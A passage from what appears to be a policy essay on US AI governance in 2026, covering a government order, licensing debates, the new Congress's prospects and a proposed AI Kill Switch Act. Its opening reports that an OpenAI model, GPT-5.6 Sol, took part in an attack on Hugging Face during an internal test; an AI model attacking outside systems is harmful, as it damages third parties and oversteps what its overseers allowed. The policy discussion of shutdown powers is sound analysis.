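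The attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, so even a strict decision about the release would not have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it. The preview dealt with who could use the model, whereas A Narrow Path would also have required OpenAI to justify the test.

The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that the June order was voluntary only in name and created a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime. Its strongest point is that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Events support the claim that leading companies now need the government's consent in practice. But the power used against Fable came from export law, not the order, and the agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. "Licensing" also makes the process sound more orderly than it was. An applicant for a licence knows what to submit and can usually appeal against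 a refusal, while Anthropic had to negotiate for more than two weeks over a standard it had not seen.

The United States briefly used a stronger power than any in the EU's Act, with less explanation. Supporters of A Narrow Path can take some encouragement from this, since it showed that a government can take a leading model off the market within hours. The episode also suggests that getting the power to stop a model is easier than agreeing on a standard for using that power.

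### What the new Congress could pass

The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for an American law. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

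The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes emerging bipartisan support for several ideas, from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. A kill switch requirement looks much more likely to pass than a ban. Wiblin sees signs that this requirement, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents to Congress could win enough votes to override a veto.

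A Democrat and a Republican sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models the department considered too dangerous. The companies would have to build the technical means to do so. The bill would give the government the power to stop a system, as ControlAI proposes, but would not include ControlAI's requirement of prior permission. The department would still need to decide what evidence makes a model too dangerous to keep running.
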